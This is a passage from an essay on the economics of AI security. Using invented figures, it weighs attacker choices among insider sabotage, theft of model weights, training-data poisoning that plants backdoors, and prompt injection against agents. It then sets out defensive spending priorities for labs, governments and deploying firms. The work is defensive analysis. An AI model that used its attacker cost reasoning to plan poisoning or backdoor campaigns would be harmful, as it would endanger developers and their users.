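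The developer cares more about its own losses than about the state's. Suppose sabotage by an insider would cost it $500 million and has a 20% chance of success, for an expected loss of $100 million. If the attacker never changes method, a control that halves the insider's chance saves $50 million. If the state responds by switching to theft, with a 10% chance of success, the saving depends on how much a theft would cost the developer. At $300 million, the expected loss would fall to $30 million, a saving of $70 million. At $1,500 million, it would rise to $150 million, so the control would increase the expected loss by $50 million. A developer should therefore consider what a blocked attacker will try next, and avoid pushing him towards a more harmful attack.

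Displacement matters less if the state can attack by several routes at once. The most capable cyber powers run many operations each year, and a state that wants both a backdoor and a copy of the weights may pursue them together. Blocking insiders then removes the whole $10 million, as in the simpler model. A state is more likely to switch routes when both would gain it much the same thing, since a second backdoor in the same model adds little to the first.

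### Cheap attacks and reliable ones

Corpus poisoning has the lowest cost in the example and the lowest payoff. For a backdoor worth *V* million dollars, an insider brings the state 0.2*V* − 10, and poisoning brings 0.02*V* − 0.6. Poisoning therefore brings more than an insider only when the backdoor is worth less than about $52 million.

When the prize is worth less than $52 million, poisoning is a better choice for the attacker than recruiting an insider, though it loses money if the prize is under $30 million. For a $40 million prize, poisoning earns $0.2 million, while recruiting an insider loses $2 million. For a $1,000 million prize, the insider earns $190 million and poisoning $19 million. Attackers should therefore care most about keeping costs down when the prize is small and about reliability when it is large. A developer whose model goes into military systems has more reason to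 worry about insiders than one whose model writes advertisements.

Poisoning would become this state's best route if its chance of success rose above 10.6 per cent. That threshold falls to 2.6 per cent once the developer has halved the chances of insiders and thieves, because the state's best alternative is then worth only $2 million. Measured inclusion rates vary so much between pipelines that nobody can say with confidence that poisoning's true chance of success is 2 per cent rather than 3. A developer with strong access controls should therefore take poisoning more seriously than a developer without them.

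A patient state could also run several poisoning campaigns. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 18 per cent. The payoff would be about $12 million, more than one recruit brings. But all ten would face the same filters and post-training, so they would probably tend to fail together. The state could recruit more insiders too, though each costs far more than another set of web pages.

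### Attackers who try harder

An attacker may also respond to a defence by putting more effort into the same route. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an active attacker to Gordon and Loeb's model and finds that the best level of defence spending is then generally well above their figure. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can also make that level jump.

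Bono (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Adversarial Discount*, because in his model an attacker who invests in AI becomes more dangerous and also learns to evade the defender's existing tools, making them less effective. The more tools a defender has deployed, the more an attacker gains by evading them.

Bono then asks what happens when the defender has to watch several routes. He compares the effect of a little more attacking effort with that of a little more defensive effort. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. If a fixed team of analysts divides its attention equally among *N* routes, the ratio at the start of the contest is

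*R = R₁ × N / (1 + g(N − 1))*

where *R₁* is the ratio for a single route and *g* measures how far a warning on one route helps the team detect attacks on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

Suppose *R₁* is 0.5 (an invented figure), so the defender has the advantage on any single route. With four routes and no sharing of warnings, *R* rises to 2 and the attacker has the advantage. Sharing warnings lowers *R* to 0.8 if *g* is 0.5, and to 0.5 if *g* is 1. The defender can therefore gain more from sharing warnings between routes than from buying better alarms.

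In the opening scenario of *AI Integrity*, a team that connected the phishing of engineers with the surge of unusual code in public repositories would have had reason to stop the next training run.

Bono assumes that all routes are alike and gives no measured value for *g*. He also warns that linking warnings doesn't stop a compromise that arrives through a supplier, though it may help once the attacker starts to exploit it. A company that buys a backdoored model is in that position. He doesn't expect better detection to make a state give up on a target it badly wants. It pushes the state towards simpler attacks, which are less powerful but harder to connect.

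### Weak links and free riders

A model's security usually depends on several organisations, including the developer, its data vendors and its cloud provider. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguishes three ways their efforts can combine and shows that their incentives depend on which one applies.

| How efforts combine | What determines security | Who sets the level if everyone acts alone | Example in AI |
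|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Whoever gains most relative to cost; the rest free ride | Cleaning a shared public dataset |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | Whoever gains least relative to cost | Guarding every copy of the weights |
| Best shot | The highest effort | Whoever gains most relative to cost; the rest free ride | Inventing a backdoor detector that anyone can use |

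The AI examples are not Varian's, and real cases are often mixtures. But the division shows why the same developer might underspend on one defence and waste money on another. Each developer may spend too little on cleaning a shared dataset because it hopes somebody else will do it. If a careless contractor holds a copy of the weights, the developer may do better to pay for the contractor's security, or take away the contractor's copy, than to improve its own servers.

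Varian finds that when costs vary between organisations, adding participants makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one that can do the work cheaply. But it makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include one for which security is expensive. Each new vendor with write access to post-training data therefore adds risk, even if it is as careful as the average vendor.

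When security depends on everyone's total effort, Varian recommends fining whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to the harm done to everyone else. When it depends on the weakest link, he favours a standard of care, under which only organisations that fall short pay. This supports minimum standards wherever one careless company can expose the rest.

Varian also considers a contest in which the chance of failure depends on the difference between the defender's and the attacker's efforts. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can.

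Suppose a unit of effort costs a developer $2 million and an attacker $100,000 (all figures here are invented). The developer is protecting $500 million, so its ratio of cost to value is 0.004. If the attacker's prize is $10 million, his ratio is 0.01 and he gives up. If it is $100 million, his ratio is 0.001 and the developer has to make the maximum defensive effort. The switch comes at a prize of $25 million, where the two ratios are equal. Real contests are rarely so clear-cut, but a model that becomes more valuable to attackers can need much more protection even if the attacks stay the same.

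### Who faces a determined attacker?

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that not every user can face an attacker who keeps trying until he finds a way in, although security advice often assumes one and so requires the defender to block every possible attack. With two billion internet users, even two million criminals would leave a thousand users for each one. Criminals also have to make a profit after covering the costs of failed attempts, finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

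Herley separates attacks whose costs barely rise with the number of victims, such as spam, from those that need work on each victim, such as bribery. Mass attacks are cheap but hard to hide, because a message that reaches millions alerts defenders and rival criminals.

For attacks that need individual work, the problem is finding somebody worth attacking. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, so he has to find signs that are 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Without them, he loses more on unprofitable targets than he earns on profitable ones. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that such an attacker needs value to be both visible and concentrated among few people, as wealth is in the United States, where fewer than 2 per cent of people have more than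 the average.

The old assumption of a persistent attacker is about right for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them, they are well known, and each holds something very valuable. Most companies that use their models are more likely to face the same prompt injection as thousands of others, so the assumption is too pessimistic for them.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that an attacker who targets everyone at once faces the sum of their defences, because the attack has to be profitable on average. If half of all companies limit what their agents can do, a mass campaign earns about half as much and may no longer be worth running, which would protect the other half too. A defence that would fail against a determined spy can therefore be worth buying to stop criminals.

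There are two reasons to be careful in applying this work to AI. First, as Bono points out, AI uses computing power to do tasks that used to require a skilled person. An agent that can research each victim and write a convincing message makes individual attacks behave more like mass ones. Second, corpus poisoning can make a large-scale attack hard to notice, because a backdoor can reach every user without alerting any of them.

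### Waiting to see where the attacks fall

A developer that doesn't know which route attackers prefer could defend lightly at first, see where they strike, and then fix that weakness. When attacks are easy to notice and each one does little damage, this can be cheaper than defending every route from the start, because the developer avoids paying for controls that nobody would have tested.

Whether to buy a control now or wait depends on how long an attack would go unnoticed. In an invented example, a control costs $10 million a year and would stop an attack that has a 10 per cent chance of happening that year. The attack does $20 million of damage each month until somebody notices it. If the attack goes unnoticed for one month, the expected loss is $2 million and waiting is cheaper. If it goes unnoticed for nine months, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the expected loss is $18 million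 and the control is cheaper. At five months, the expected loss equals the cost of the control.

If the attack stays hidden, the developer also learns very little by waiting, and may still be waiting for evidence when the damage is done.

Waiting is also a poor policy when the damage is permanent or the defence is slow to build. Nobody can recover stolen weights, and a developer that starts recording its data sources only after finding a backdoor will have no such records for the models it has already trained. Waiting makes most sense for prompt injection against agents with few permissions, where the harm is small and a fix can follow within days. A company can also learn from attacks on others, but only if the victims report them.

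### A spending order for three defenders

A laboratory, a government and a company that deploys models face different attackers and bear different losses, so they should spend on different defences first. The priorities below are judgements, because most of the figures needed to calculate them don't exist.

| Priority | Laboratory | Government | Company that deploys models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access limits, two-person approval, linked logs and signed models | Shared detection research and threat reporting | Limits on what agents can do |
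| 2 | Protection for models in use | Minimum standards, with tests to enforce them | A model that resists injection, and filters |
| 3 | Cheap data measures and provenance records | Help for laboratories against the most capable states | Independent review of the model's work |
| 4 | Heavy data filtering and fully isolated facilities | Wider monitoring of public data sources | Backdoor tests of its own |

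For laboratories, access controls come first because they work against both insiders and thieves, which leaves an attacker fewer good alternatives. Model signing belongs with them because it is cheap and blocks model swaps. Protecting models in use comes next because an attacker who can't get inside will probably turn to them. The cheap data measures shouldn't wait for the others to be complete, because provenance records take time to build.

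Data screening would become the top priority if there were evidence that outsiders can plant a useful backdoor in a frontier-sized model and that it survives all of post-training. In the invented example, a success rate of 11 per cent would be enough to put screening first for a developer with weak access controls, and 3 per cent for one with strong controls. A laboratory that publishes its weights can leave out the defences that work only against theft. If the average prompt injection cost thousands of dollars, protecting models in use could take priority over access controls.

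A government should first pay for what companies have little reason to provide. Bono argues that companies spend too much on defences that only divert attackers to other targets and too little on detection that helps everyone. He presents this as an unproved extension of his model, but it fits Varian's account of free riding.

Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre for American developers and national security agencies to share information about threats. They also want research agencies such as DARPA to recruit three programme managers, for detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure, and controlling models that might be compromised. One good detection method can serve every developer, which makes detection close to Varian's best-shot case, so a government would do better to fund a few strong teams than to spread the money evenly.

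Minimum standards come second because a thief needs only one poorly guarded laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne would begin with voluntary guidance from NIST. That may be enough for companies that already want to improve, but a thief can still target one that ignores the guidance.

The order of spending would change if a model could greatly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Suppose, with invented figures, that its theft would do $100 billion of damage and that government help would cut the chance of theft from 5 to 4 per cent. That help would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion, probably more than any research programme could be expected to in the same year, so it should come first. The same would apply if one laboratory moved far ahead of the others, because protecting it would then matter more than raising the general standard of security.

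A company that buys access to a model can't inspect the training data, and its supplier guards the weights, but the company controls what its agents are allowed to do. Limiting their permissions reduces the damage from prompt injections and many backdoors, because these attacks have to make an agent act to do harm.

Suppose a company expects to lose $2 million a year to prompt injection and $200,000 a year to a backdoor in its supplier's model (both figures are invented). If tighter permissions halved both losses, the company would save $1.1 million a year. A perfect backdoor detector would save at most $200,000, so the company should leave backdoor detection to its supplier and ask for evidence that it has been done.

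A defence contractor or a major software supplier should put independent review first, using people or a model from another developer to check the code its model writes. Such a company is valuable enough for an attacker to target specifically, and tighter permissions won't stop a coding model from writing subtly unsafe code, because the model has to be allowed to write code. A company that fine-tunes its own models should prioritise controlling access to its datasets and weights, because it has taken on part of the laboratory's job. A company that uses only a chatbot with no access to files or payments can spend very little on defence beyond checking the answers it relies on.
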